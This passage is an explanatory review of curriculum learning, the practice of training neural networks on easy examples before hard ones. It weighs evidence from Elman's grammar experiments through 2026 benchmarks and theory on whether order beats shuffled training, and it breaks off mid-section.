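# Curriculum learning: does the order of training matter, and is it necessary?

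## What is a curriculum, and what is claimed for it?

Curriculum learning means training a machine-learning system on easier examples first and harder ones later, much as a school teaches addition before algebra. In the standard method, called shuffled training, engineers feed the system all the training examples in random order. The name "curriculum learning" dates from 2009, but the idea has older roots in animal training and in 1990s experiments on how neural networks learn grammar. Its advocates have claimed that ordering the examples makes learning faster, makes the finished system better, leaves the system better organised inside, and is necessary for learning some things. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, but writers often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

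### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. A single number, the loss, measures how far off they still are. Gradient descent works out, for every weight at once, which small change would lower the loss, and then moves the weights a little in that direction:

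w ← w − η · ∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, hence the minus sign. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, pictured the loss as a landscape in which training walks downhill from a random starting point. The walk may end in the deepest valley or in a local minimum, a shallower hollow from which every small step leads up.

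Computing the gradient over millions of examples for every step would be wasteful, so practitioners estimate it from a small batch, take the step, and move on to the next batch. One pass through the whole collection is an epoch. Practitioners shuffle the examples so that each batch is a random sample, whose gradient on average points the same way as the full one. A batch of only cat photographs would push the weights towards answering "cat" to everything, and a batch of dogs would then push them back. Practitioners also shuffle because they commonly hold that training data should resemble the data on which the system will be tested. Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021) point out in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* that a curriculum runs counter to this view.

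Elman gave two reasons why the order of training might matter. First, a network does not store past examples. Each example only changes the weights slightly, and the next change starts from there, so the network cannot drop a bad hypothesis and jump to a very different one. Second, the networks of his day were most malleable at the start of training. Their units had an S-shaped response that flattens at both ends, and as the weights grow, the units drift towards the flat parts, where even a large error produces little change. Many modern networks use units with a different response shape, so the second reason applies less directly to them.

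Generalisation is performance on examples that the network did not see in training. Elman illustrated why it is not automatic. Suppose the strings 101101, 000000 and 001100 belong to class 1, and 010110, 111011 and 000111 to class 0. The new string 011101 belongs to class 0 if the rule for class 1 is "the second half mirrors the first", but to class 1 if the rule is "an even number of ones" or "a zero in fifth place". All three rules fit the six training strings, so only new examples can reveal which one a network has learned. Robustness, a related property, is performance that holds up when someone alters the inputs, for example by adding noise to a photograph.

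A representation is the pattern of internal activity and weights by which a network encodes what it has learned. In one of Elman's networks, which processed sentences word by word, a single direction in the activity of the 70 internal units encoded whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural, and continued to do so while the network processed a subordinate clause. Two networks can give identical answers but have different representations.

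### The algorithm, on ten examples

Curriculum learning adds to ordinary training a scoring function, which ranks the examples by difficulty, and a pacing function, which sets when the harder ones are introduced. For example, if a network is learning addition from ten sums, the score could be the number of digits in the two numbers plus the number of carries.

| Sum | Digits | Carries | Score | Enters in stage |
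|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 + 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 + 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 12 + 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 26 + 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 31 + 42 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 58 + 27 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 67 + 85 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 146 + 385 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 678 + 954 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

The pacing function makes four sums available in the first stage (20 steps), seven in the second (35 steps) and all ten in the third (50 steps). At each step, the network trains on a random batch of two of the available sums. Nothing else about the training changes.

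After 210 draws, the network has seen each of the four easiest sums 30 times on average, each of the middle three 20 times, and each of the hardest three 10 times. A shuffled run of the same length would have shown it every sum about 21 times. The most natural comparison, curriculum against shuffling, therefore changes both the order of the examples and how often each appears. Many experiments change a third thing as well, by giving the curriculum network easy examples that the shuffled network never sees. To isolate the effect of order, an experimenter would shuffle the same 210 draws and train a second network on them.

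Researchers can choose both functions in many ways. A person can write the scoring rule by hand, as here. *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* (2018) uses a second classifier to rank the examples, for tasks where human judgements of difficulty are unreliable or too expensive. Hacohen and Weinshall (2019) tried several pacing functions on standard image datasets in *On the Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*.

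A formal definition comes from the paper that gave the method its name, by Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*. Let P(z) be the target distribution, the mix of examples z that the network must finally master. At stage λ, which runs from 0 to 1, the network trains on a reweighted version of it:

Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) · P(z), with 0 ≤ W_λ(z) ≤ 1 and W_1(z) = 1

The sequence counts as a curriculum if no example's weight W ever falls as λ grows and the entropy of Q, a measure of its variety, keeps rising. The ten sums meet both conditions, because a sum's weight goes from 0 to 1 when it enters and the entropy climbs from 2 bits (four equally likely sums) through 2.8 to 3.3. The conditions don't involve difficulty, so a sequence that starts with the three hardest sums and adds easier ones later also meets them. Such a hard-to-easy sequence, called an anti-curriculum, is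 the usual control in experiments and differs from an ordinary curriculum only in its scoring function.

### From pigeons to grammar

Animal trainers were teaching in stages long before computer scientists named the practice curriculum learning. In 1943 the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two colleagues, working on a wartime project for the food company General Mills, taught a pigeon to swipe at a ball. They used shaping, which rewards rough approximations of the wanted behaviour at first and then only closer and closer ones. Skinner recalled that the result amazed them, and that one of the colleagues, Keller Breland, left a promising academic career to train animals commercially (*Cumulative Record. Chapter 11*, reprinted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022). Saglietti and colleagues trace the first experiment on easy-to-hard training to a 1927 study of dogs learning visual discriminations.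 They describe staged training as nearly universal in animal research today. One standard decision-making task for mice has six stages, and without stages such training often fails entirely. Krueger and Dayan (2009), in *Flexible shaping*, argue more generally that teaching lets people and animals perform far more complex tasks than they could learn by trial and error alone.

Elman carried the idea over to neural networks. He invented a small English-like language with singular and plural agreement, verbs that do or do not take an object, and relative clauses ("boys who chase dogs see girls") that can nest inside each other. He trained a recurrent network, which takes its own previous internal state as an extra input, to predict the next word. When trained on the full language from the outset, the network failed even on its training sentences. It might get agreement right across a long clause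 but wrong between neighbouring words.

So Elman introduced the complex sentences gradually. The network made five passes through 10,000 simple sentences, then five through a fresh set with 2,500 complex sentences among 7,500 simple ones, and so on in steps of 2,500 until the fifth set contained only complex sentences. This time it learned, scoring 0.852 on a scale where 1.00 means a perfect match with the probabilities of the possible next words, and it also handled new sentences. A second version used the full language from the start but limited the network's memory, erasing its feedback after every three or four words at first and then lengthening that window in steps. The first phase took 12 passes instead of five, but the outcome was as good. Elman argued that simple sentences expose the basic categories (noun and verb, singular and plural, verb type) without the complication of nested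 clauses, and that a network that has learned those categories then searches a much smaller space. He concluded that early limits on a learner may be "a necessary prerequisite for mastering certain complex domains".

He also plotted the networks' internal activity. The network that had started small showed sharp distinctions, while the one that had started with everything showed noisy, overlapping ones. This is the earliest evidence for the claim about representations, but it is weak. Only the first network had mastered the language, and mastering it by any route may have produced the sharper distinctions.

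Elman himself knew of a case where starting with a subset of the data misleads a network instead of helping it. The exclusive-or function gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. A network that doesn't see the case of two ones until late in training typically learns plain "or", which fits the other three cases, and then cannot unlearn it.

Rohde and Plaut (1997) tried to repeat the main result in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* and could not. They used nearly the same grammar and the same size of network, and ran 240 trials, with 20 repetitions of each combination of six versions of the language and two training regimes. One regime went from simple to complex sentences, and the other used a mixture with 75% complex sentences throughout. Both lasted 26 passes. The constant mixture did better overall, and starting small did not win in any of the six versions.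 The disadvantage of starting small grew as they added constraints of meaning that make the language more like English, such as a rule that only people walk dogs. Starting small did help in one contrived language, where every sentence was complex and nothing in a main clause depended on the clause inside it.

The disagreement probably comes from the training settings. Rohde and Plaut had searched widely for a learning rate and starting weights that worked well. When they went back to settings like Elman's, the full mixture still gave the lower error (0.088 against 0.107), but both errors were more than twenty times the 0.0042 they could reach with their own settings. Elman had reported that his network failed under various settings, so tuning may not fully explain the disagreement. Still, the failure looks much more like a result of one training recipe than of the language itself. Rohde and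 Plaut added that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns before long-range ones without help from a teacher. They also argued, contrary to Elman, that simplified input can encourage inefficient representations that the network must later rebuild. Their longer article, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), reached the same conclusion about limited memory as about simplified input. *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?* calls the evidence on starting small in human learners "far from conclusive".

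### The 2009 paper

Bengio and colleagues offered a reason why order might help, which this dispute had left open. They compared a curriculum to the continuation method, a technique for minimising a function with many local minima. The method first minimises a heavily smoothed version of the function, which keeps only its broad shape, then gradually restores the detail while tracking the minimum. It is not guaranteed to find the lowest minimum, but it often finds a low one. On this view, training on easy examples first is like minimising the smoothed function first. Hacohen and Weinshall later showed that, under mild conditions, an ideal curriculum changes the shape of the function without moving its global minimum. If so, a curriculum can improve the final result only by affecting which local minimum the network reaches.

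In the paper's best-known experiment, a network with three hidden layers learned to classify 32-by-32-pixel grey images as rectangles, ellipses or triangles. The easy set contained only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network trained on the easy set until a "switch epoch", then on the full set, for at most 256 epochs in total. Bengio and colleagues ran each condition from 20 random starting points. They had tuned the learning rate and network size for training without a curriculum, which was fair to the baseline. Test error was lowest with the latest switch they tried, at epoch 128.

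The curriculum network had seen more examples, though, since the baseline was not trained on the easy set. To control for this, Bengio and colleagues trained another network on both sets combined. It did significantly worse than the best curriculum, and about as well as a curriculum that switched at epoch 16. This control matches which examples the networks were trained on, but they did not report matching how often each kind of example appeared. Even so, it is the strongest evidence in the paper that order itself improved the final result.

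In another of their tests, a linear classifier made fewer errors after training on clean examples alone than on the full noisy set, 16.3% against 17.1%. This tested the selection of examples, not their order. In a test where only the order differed, a one-layer network saw 200 examples once each and did better when they were sorted by difficulty than when they were in random order. They also trained a language model on 631 million five-word windows from Wikipedia, starting with the 5,000 most common words and adding 5,000 on each pass. It ended slightly ahead of a model that used all 20,000 words from the start, with an average log-rank for the correct word of 2.78 against 2.83 (lower is better).

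### Four claims, and three meanings of "necessary"

The weakest claim is that order speeds learning. Bengio and colleagues suggested that starting with easy examples helps because the learner wastes less time on ones it cannot yet use. A stronger claim is that order raises final performance. Experimenters can easily mistake faster learning for better final performance. If two networks stop after a fixed number of steps, the faster one will be ahead, and only longer training can show whether the other would have caught up. The 200-example test has this weakness. The shape experiment mostly avoids it, because training continued until error on held-out images reached its minimum or the 256 epochs ran out. Saglietti and colleagues solved a simple case exactly, a one-layer network that must pick a few informative inputs out of many noisy ones. A curriculum sped up learning when the network saw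 each example only once, but did little for its eventual accuracy. Later comparisons on standard image collections have also found small gains at most.

A test score cannot show whether training order improves a network's representation. Testing that claim requires comparing the internal representations of two networks with similar performance, and Elman's two networks did not perform similarly.

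The claim that a curriculum is necessary can mean three things. The strictest is that a network cannot learn the task at all without easier examples first, however long it trains. Only a proof can establish this, because a failed experiment might have succeeded with another learning rate or ten times the data, as Elman's result illustrates. The second is that shuffled training would eventually succeed, but only with an impractical number of examples or computing steps. The mice that never learn an unstaged task are probably an example, since a laboratory can train a mouse for only so many months. The third is that shuffled training reaches the same score in a practical amount of training but leaves the network with a worse internal representation, which may show only when the network has to learn something new or handle altered inputs. Rohde and Plaut's result counts against the first two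 for languages like Elman's. On the third, they only suggested that starting simple might do harm, and did not measure it.

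## Does easy-to-hard order beat shuffled data on standard benchmarks?

Easy-to-hard order usually doesn't beat shuffled data if the network trains for long enough and both runs are tuned equally carefully. On standard image collections, it has a dependable advantage mainly when training is short or many of the labels are wrong. Establishing this took more than a decade after the 2009 paper because a curriculum also changes other things about training, and the learning rate caused the most trouble.

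### Ranking images with a teacher network

In *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*, Daphna Weinshall, Gad Cohen and Dan Amir ranked photographs by difficulty automatically, since photographs have no obvious easy subset like the shapes Bengio and colleagues could pick out by hand. They ran each training image through a large network already trained on a different recognition task, recorded the activity of its second-to-last layer, and trained a simple classifier on those activity patterns. The more confident the classifier was about an image, the easier they ranked it. They compared this curriculum with an anti-curriculum and with a run that used the same schedule but a random ranking.

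The curriculum always sped up early learning, but it raised final accuracy only when learning was hard. One task was to distinguish five kinds of small mammal from CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. A network with 1,208,101 weights learned this task faster with the curriculum but reached the same final accuracy as without it. A network with only 4,557 weights both learned faster and finished with higher accuracy with the curriculum. The gain was larger for the similar-looking mammals than for an easy set of camels, clocks, buses, dolphins and orchids. Strong regularisation, which constrains a network so that it doesn't fit its training data too closely, harmed every schedule, but the curriculum least.

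Weinshall and colleagues also proved a result about speed for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the data. They defined an example's difficulty by Ψ, the error that even the best possible weights make on it. One training step on that example reduces the squared distance to the best weights by, on average,

A − 4η² · E[r²] · Ψ²

Here η is the learning rate, r is the length of the example's input vector, E is an average over examples, and A collects the terms that do not involve difficulty. An example that the best weights get wrong pulls the current weights off course. These pulls cancel on average, but each one adds noise that grows with Ψ², so easy examples give faster progress. Linear regression has only one minimum, so the theorem cannot explain a better final result.

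Hacohen and Weinshall repeated the 2018 experiments a year later because the originals had not tuned the learning rate separately for each condition. A curriculum starts with a small pool of easy images, whose gradients point in more similar directions than those of random images. Successive steps therefore add up instead of partly cancelling, much like raising the learning rate. If the shuffled network's learning rate is too low, a curriculum can perform better just by compensating for it.

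So they searched about as many settings for shuffled training as for the curriculum. In their main test, on 2,500 training images of small mammals with 50 repetitions, the curriculum still learned faster and reached higher final accuracy. The random ranking did about as well as ordinary shuffling, so the ranking by difficulty made the difference in this test. The gain was larger on CIFAR-100 than on the easier ten-class CIFAR-10, and smaller with VGG, a widely used network design. Most of the gain came at the start of training. Using only the easiest images for a while and then all of them worked about as well as a gradual schedule.

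Accuracy also depended on which network's errors determined the image ranking. Using the errors of an identical network that had finished training raised accuracy, while using those of the network still in training lowered it.

### Thousands of orderings

In the largest test, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020, *When Do Curricula Work?*) trained more than 25,000 networks on standard image datasets. They combined each of 180 pacing functions, which set how quickly the pool of available images grows, with three orders: easy to hard, hard to easy, and random. In the third case, the pool grows on the same schedule, but images enter it at random.

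Accuracy varies from run to run, so the best of 180 schedules will look good even if none of them has any effect. With three runs per schedule, luck alone would put the best schedule's average about one and a half standard deviations (of a single run) above the overall average. Wu and colleagues therefore trained 540 networks on shuffled data, the same number of runs as 180 schedules with three runs each, and calculated three baselines: the plain average, the best average among 180 groups of three, and the average of the three best runs.

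With ordinary training times, the curricula gave marginal benefits at most, and random order did at least as well as easy-to-hard order. The random-order networks saw easy and hard images mixed together from the first step, and their training differed from plain shuffling only in that the pool of images started small and grew. Any gain they made over plain shuffling therefore came from the growing pool, not from difficulty. The curriculum networks did no better, so their small gains probably came from the growing pool too. Wu and colleagues also found that networks trained on shuffled data learn examples in a highly consistent order without a curriculum, which may be why imposing an order adds so little.

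"When Do Curricula Work?" also tested shorter training budgets of 17,600, 1,760 and 352 steps, and the results changed. Easy-to-hard order had a clear advantage at the two smaller budgets, but random and hard-to-easy order did not. A network cannot learn the hard images in only 352 steps, so time spent on them is largely wasted.

Easy-to-hard order also beat shuffled data when between 20% and 80% of the training labels were corrupted. A cat labelled "truck" looks like a very hard example, so a curriculum introduces it late. Part of the gain probably comes from filtering out wrong labels, since the network spends most of its training on correctly labelled images.

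Hacohen and Weinshall agree with Wu and colleagues that a growing pool of random images does about as well as shuffling, but the two groups disagree on whether ranking images by difficulty adds anything in ordinary training. The most likely reason is the scale of the tests. Hacohen and Weinshall got their clearest gain from a moderate-sized network with 2,500 images, and their gains shrank with a stronger network.

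### How a badly chosen setting can look like a curriculum gain

Weber, Jumelet and colleagues (2023), in *Curriculum Learning with Adam*, traced one apparent success of curriculum learning to its cause. They started from "commentaries", a published method in which a teacher network gives every training example a weight between 0 and 1, and learns to choose weights that make a student network do well on held-out data. The teacher learned to favour examples with low loss early on and gradually include the rest, much like a textbook curriculum. Students also learned faster with these weights, as the commentaries paper had reported.

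The students learned just as fast when every example in a batch was given the batch's average weight, so that the teacher's choices between examples no longer mattered. Simple rules that raised the weight of all examples over time, regardless of the data, sometimes gave a similar gain.

The explanation lay in Adam, a popular optimiser, which is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Leaving out some details, Adam changes each weight w by

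−η · m / √v

where m is a running average of recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. In the default settings m looks back over roughly ten steps and v over roughly a thousand. While gradients stay about the same size, the division cancels that size out. If gradients grow, m catches up quickly but √v still reflects the smaller gradients of the past, so Adam takes larger steps. For example, if a gradient grows steadily from zero, the step after 100 updates is about 1.5 times as large as it would be with a constant gradient. The teacher's rising weights made the gradients grow in this way, and so had the same effect as a higher learning rate.

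Weber and colleagues tested this by setting both of Adam's decay rates to 0.99, so that m and v average over the same span of past gradients. The ratio m/√v then cannot exceed 1, however the gradients change. This removed both the extra step size and the faster learning. They also varied the learning rate over three orders of magnitude, and the teacher helped only at very low values.

Ordinary hand-made curricula can have the same effect, because difficulty often correlates with gradient size. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. They ordered the examples by length or by loss, and used two learning rates, one five times the other.

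| Learning rate | Order of examples | Accuracy at step 750 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | Shuffled | 77.8% | 88.2% |
| Too low | By length | 82.8% | 87.8% |
| Too low | By loss | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| Well chosen | Shuffled | 87.6% | 90.1% |
| Well chosen | By length | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Well chosen | By loss | 79.5% | 90.0% |

At the low learning rate, stopping at step 750 would show a curriculum gain of five or six points. Raising the learning rate improved the shuffled network by almost ten points.

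Adam cannot explain every curriculum gain, since Hacohen and Weinshall trained with plain gradient descent, but it may explain some of the 2018 results. The experiment with the large network combined Adam with a slow learning rate, a combination that Weber and colleagues found can produce misleading speed-ups. The random-ranking control would not have caught such a speed-up, because a random ranking does not produce the growth in gradients that comes with harder images.

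### Results from 2025 and 2026

A poorly chosen learning rate can also hide the benefit of easy-to-hard order. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) calculates the best order for a simple model in which a one-layer network learns to match another network's classifications. With strong regularisation, hard-first order gave the best final result. Once the learning rate was also properly adjusted, easy-to-hard order was best in every setting the paper considers, because harder examples benefit from a lower rate.

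An experiment on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result, although shuffling still did best. In *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework*, Kommalage, Mohottala and colleagues (2026) used a teacher to rank the 50,000 training images by difficulty and divided them into five equal groups. The network started on the easiest group and gained another every 20 epochs. With a single learning-rate schedule for the whole run, ResNet-18, a common image network, reached 89.20% accuracy on shuffled data, 86.13% with the curriculum, 84.44% with the same stages but randomly chosen images, and 79.94% with the anti-curriculum. When the learning rate restarted at every stage, the anti-curriculum rose to 86.43% and the curriculum to 87.53%, while shuffling with the same restarts reached 88.30%. With the VGG-16 network, even the randomly staged images slightly beat the curriculum.

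The staged networks probably did worse partly because they trained less. If an epoch is one pass through the images available at the time, they made only 60% as many updates as the shuffled network.

Kommalage and colleagues see more promise in the curriculum as a way to train on less data. After the first stage, the network trained on the easiest fifth of the images scored 69.81%, against 61.13% for one trained on a random fifth. Neither network had yet seen any other images, so this compares two selections of data and gives little evidence about order. Selecting the easy images also required a teacher trained on the whole collection. A teacher trained on a tenth of it could hardly tell easy images from hard ones.

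The best recent evidence that order itself matters comes from synthetic tasks. In *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026) built 12 tasks whose difficulty they could adjust in 33 ways, and trained transformers on them with three training budgets. Their curriculum gradually shifted the sampling from mostly easy to mostly hard levels. Averaged over all levels, it scored about the same as shuffling, with 56.6% for both at the smallest budget and 93.2% against 92.7% at the largest. On the hardest level, it led by 6.4 points at the smallest budget and 3.7 at the largest. The smaller lead with longer training suggests that the curriculum's advantage is at least partly faster learning.

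Shin and Alvarez-Melis then added a control that earlier studies lacked. They trained networks on a constant mixture that gave each level the same total exposure as the curriculum did. These networks did not show the curriculum's gains on the hardest level. Hard-to-easy order, with the same exposure, did worse than easy-to-hard order on that level in 92 of 99 comparisons.

A network trained from easy to hard has just practised hard examples when it is tested, while one trained from hard to easy may have begun to forget them. Recent practice could therefore produce some of the advantage of easy-to-hard order, even if the easy examples did not prepare the network for the hard ones. The effects were also much weaker for existing models fine-tuned on real data.

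### What a fair test needs

A fair test gives both networks the same number of weight updates and counts the computing time spent on the ranking, including any time spent training a teacher. If the teacher learned from other images, its ranking also carries information that the shuffled network doesn't have. Ranking with an identical, already trained network, as Hacohen and Weinshall did, avoids this outside information but requires training the network twice.

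The shuffled baseline needs its learning rate tuned with as many trials as the curriculum got, and enough runs to measure how much results vary by chance. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) reports that random order matched or beat a curriculum's best score at three of five training steps but was less stable. The paper tested only one random ordering, so the instability could be specific to that ordering.

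Two further controls separate the effect of order from the other things a curriculum changes. One, used by Wu and colleagues, grows the pool of examples on the same schedule but in random order, which controls for the size of the dataset. The other reshuffles the examples the curriculum drew, as with the ten sums, which controls for the choice of examples. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) applies a similar check to language data.

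Experiments also need to control for the optimiser's state, since its running averages carry information from the early, easy phase into the later one. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) suggests swapping the curriculum while holding the optimiser's state fixed, and notes that researchers rarely separate the effects of the two.

Even careful experiments are hard to compare. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *CurBench*, give the example of two methods whose inventors tested them on the same handwritten digits with the same network. One test used the standard labels and the other an imbalanced set, so we can't tell from the published scores which method is better.

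## Why does shuffled training so often do as well?

Shuffled training often does as well because neural networks learn simple patterns before complicated ones regardless of the order of the examples, so an easy-to-hard schedule mostly repeats what the network does anyway. It probably also does as well because a long final phase of training can erase the easy phase's effect on the weights, and because a large network is likely to find a good solution from a random start without a curriculum. The evidence for these explanations is decent, but the clearest evidence comes from models far simpler than the ones engineers use.

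### Simple patterns come first

Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias (people seem to have one too). Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed number and adds up the results, so it can't use any interplay between pixels. Their measure is

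μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

Here Y is the correct label, F the network's answer and L the linear classifier's answer. I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity gives about another. The second term is the information the network's answer adds about the label once we know the linear classifier's answer. When that term is zero, the linear classifier accounts for everything the network gets right.

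Early in training, a linear classifier could account for almost everything the networks knew about the labels. In one task, networks had to tell the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network matched the linear classifier's accuracy, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of what the network knew about the labels, whereas an equally informative random classifier would have accounted for 31%. The network later learned more complicated rules, but it still got right what the linear classifier had, even after fitting every training example. On a toy problem with 10% of the labels wrong, the boundary between the classes was almost straight at first and bent around the wrong labels only at the end.

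The meaning of "simple" is less obvious for photographs. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, defined it by the statistics of the data. The lowest-order statistic is the average image of each class. The next is the covariance, which describes how pairs of pixels vary together, and higher-order statistics describe relations among three or more pixels. In their mathematical analysis, a single artificial neuron first uses the difference between the class averages, then corrects for the covariance, and then begins to use the higher-order statistics.

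To test a full-sized network, they made copies of CIFAR-10 that preserved only some of these statistics. The crudest copy matched only the averages and covariances of each class, so its pictures contained no recognisable objects. For about the first 50 steps, a ResNet-18 trained on those pictures classified real photographs as well as one trained on real photographs. Networks trained on two more realistic copies, made with image generators, kept level for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

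Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the test by training on real images and testing on altered ones. One alteration shifted each pixel's values to match those typical of another class. A Pekinese dog altered towards "goldfish" still looks like a dog, with slightly redder fur. Between roughly step 16 and step 4,096, the networks tended to classify the altered images as the new class, most of all around step 512. After that, they no longer did. Language models went through a similar phase with artificial text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single words or word pairs. They got better at predicting it, then worse, and later better again, once they could pick up its patterns from the preceding text.

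Bengio and colleagues compared a curriculum to minimising a smoothed version of the loss before the detailed one. If a network at first responds only to averages and covariances, shuffled training already does something much like that. The same may hold for more abstract tasks. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) showed in *SGD learning on neural networks* that training on staircase functions, whose parts build on one another, finds the relevant inputs in sequence.

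Different networks also learn individual images in a similar order. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur named this the implicit curriculum in *When Do Curricula Work?*. For 142 combinations of network design and training method, they recorded the epoch from which the network classified each CIFAR-10 image correctly for the rest of training. The order was much the same within a family of networks, but less similar between convolutional networks, which are designed for images, and fully connected ones.

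They then tried to change that order. Under a schedule that withheld four-fifths of the images for most of training, starting with the easiest images barely changed it, while starting with the hardest made networks learn difficult images sooner. Yet networks trained on the best hard-first schedules were about as accurate as the others. If the natural order were important for accuracy, disrupting it should have made the networks less accurate. So simplicity bias explains well why easy-first training adds little on these datasets, but it doesn't show that networks succeed there because of the order in which they learn.

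### Do language models follow a curriculum of their own?

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for an order of learning that models share during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Under their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, skills emerge in a stable order that is similar across models, and the parts of a skill emerge before the whole.

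To test it, Liu and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, naming a country's capital, turning "run" into "running" and translating a word. They also wrote 38 composite tasks that chain such steps together. One turns "run" into "RUNNING", and another translates the Spanish "hola" and reverses the result to get "olleh". They tested ten models from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia), ranging from 410 million to 13 billion weights, using about 20 copies of each that its developers had saved during training and published. They counted a skill as having emerged at the first copy that scored above 80%.

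The models learned copying and easy pronoun questions first, then converting between upper and lower case, then plurals and verb forms, then translation. They learned most of the harder and composite tasks last or not at all. Liu and colleagues compared models with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two models acquire the skills in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged .81 over the 45 pairs of models and ranged from .64 to .93. It was .87 for two LLM360 models, even though one was trained mostly on ordinary language and the other with much more computer code.

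Composites emerged no earlier than their parts in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases a composite came before one of its parts, and in three it came before both. If a composite and its two parts emerged in random order, the composite would come last only a third of the time, so the pattern is real. It is probably a little weaker than 54 of 76 suggests, because ties count in its favour and there could be many ties with 20 copies. Composites that involve spelling a word backwards also mostly stayed at zero accuracy, so they couldn't come before their parts. All three composites that came before both parts involved finding a first letter. The example given for the simple version of that task is a whole sentence, while the composites use single words, so the "simple" task may have been harder.

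Agreement between models also depends on how emergence is defined. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold at a fraction of each model's best score, the average correlation fell to about .5, and some pairs of models hardly agreed. They argue that a fixed threshold is the better measure, because a weak model can reach 80% of a poor best score without being able to do the task. That seems right, although it limits the finding to skills that models master.

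They found traces of the order inside the models too. For each task, they averaged the internal activity that accompanied correct answers to get a function vector. Tasks with similar vectors had similar learning curves. From this similarity alone, they could predict the curve of a composite task they had left out, explaining 68% to 84% of its variation depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the average error in predicted accuracy rose by 13.5 percentage points, so simple tasks evidently don't capture everything about learning to combine steps.

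None of this shows that the order is necessary. Suppose a model learns to form plurals and to capitalise independently, and reaches 85% on each. If it applies one skill after the other, it will get about 72% of capitalised plurals right, which is too low to count as learned. The combined skill then appears later even though neither skill helped the model learn the other. Some skills may also come early because ordinary text contains more practice at them. For example, it contains far more copying than translation of single Spanish words. Either cause would produce the same order in every model trained on web text.

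To show that one skill prepares a model for another, an experimenter would have to remove the first from the training data and see whether the model learned the second later or not at all. Liu and colleagues observed models that others had trained, and they don't claim that the dependencies they built into the tasks exist inside the models. Huang, Wen and Chi (2026) do link easier problems to harder ones in *The Implicit Curriculum*, a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for correct final answers. They analysed transformers training on problems of mixed difficulty with no schedule. In their analysis, easier problems become learnable first, and learning them makes the harder ones learnable, so the easy problems matter a great deal even though nobody has to put them first.

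### When later training erases the easy phase

Repeated training on the same examples can erase a curriculum's early advantage. Saglietti and colleagues analysed a one-layer network that learned faster with a curriculum when it saw each example once. The advantage disappeared when the network trained repeatedly on stored examples until its weights settled, which is closer to standard practice.

The reason is the shape of the loss, which in this model is a bowl with a single lowest point. The easy phase moves the weights to the bottom of one bowl. When the data change, the bowl changes too, and training moves the weights from there to the new lowest point. The easy phase therefore affects only the starting position for later training, and the last portion of the data determines where the weights end up.

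Many curricula keep the easy examples when they add harder ones, as in the ten sums, where the last stage contains all ten. That last stage is identical to shuffled training, so if the model has a bowl-shaped loss and the stage lasts long enough, both methods finish with the same weights.

Saglietti and colleagues restored a benefit by changing the loss in the later phase to

L_hard(w) + (γ/2) · ‖w − w_easy‖²

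where w_easy stands for the weights at the end of the easy phase. The added term is a penalty that grows as the weights move away from them. Take a single weight whose ideal value is 1. Suppose the easy examples lead to 0.9, and the noisy hard ones would on their own lead to 0.4, with a loss of (w − 0.4)²/2. With γ = 0 the network ends at 0.4 and has forgotten the easy phase. With γ = 4 it ends at (0.4 + 4 × 0.9)/5 = 0.8. A very large γ would hold it at 0.9 and stop it learning anything from the hard examples, which is a loss if they contain something the easy ones lack.

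The idea for the penalty came from methods that stop a network forgetting an old task when it learns a new one. With a suitable γ, the gain in test performance could be large, depending partly on what fraction of the inputs were informative. The usual comparison of a curriculum with shuffling may therefore test a weak form of curriculum, because nothing in it protects what the network learned early. The penalty may not help a large image network as much. The loss of a network with hidden layers has many low points, and starting with easy examples could in principle determine which one training reaches.

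### Large networks need less help

In *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery*, Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues (2024) studied a case where the easy phase can do that. The data form four clouds of points, to the north, south, east and west of a centre. The north and south clouds belong to one class, and the east and west clouds belong to the other. No straight line separates the classes, so the problem is related to the exclusive-or function. The data also have many other dimensions that contain only noise.

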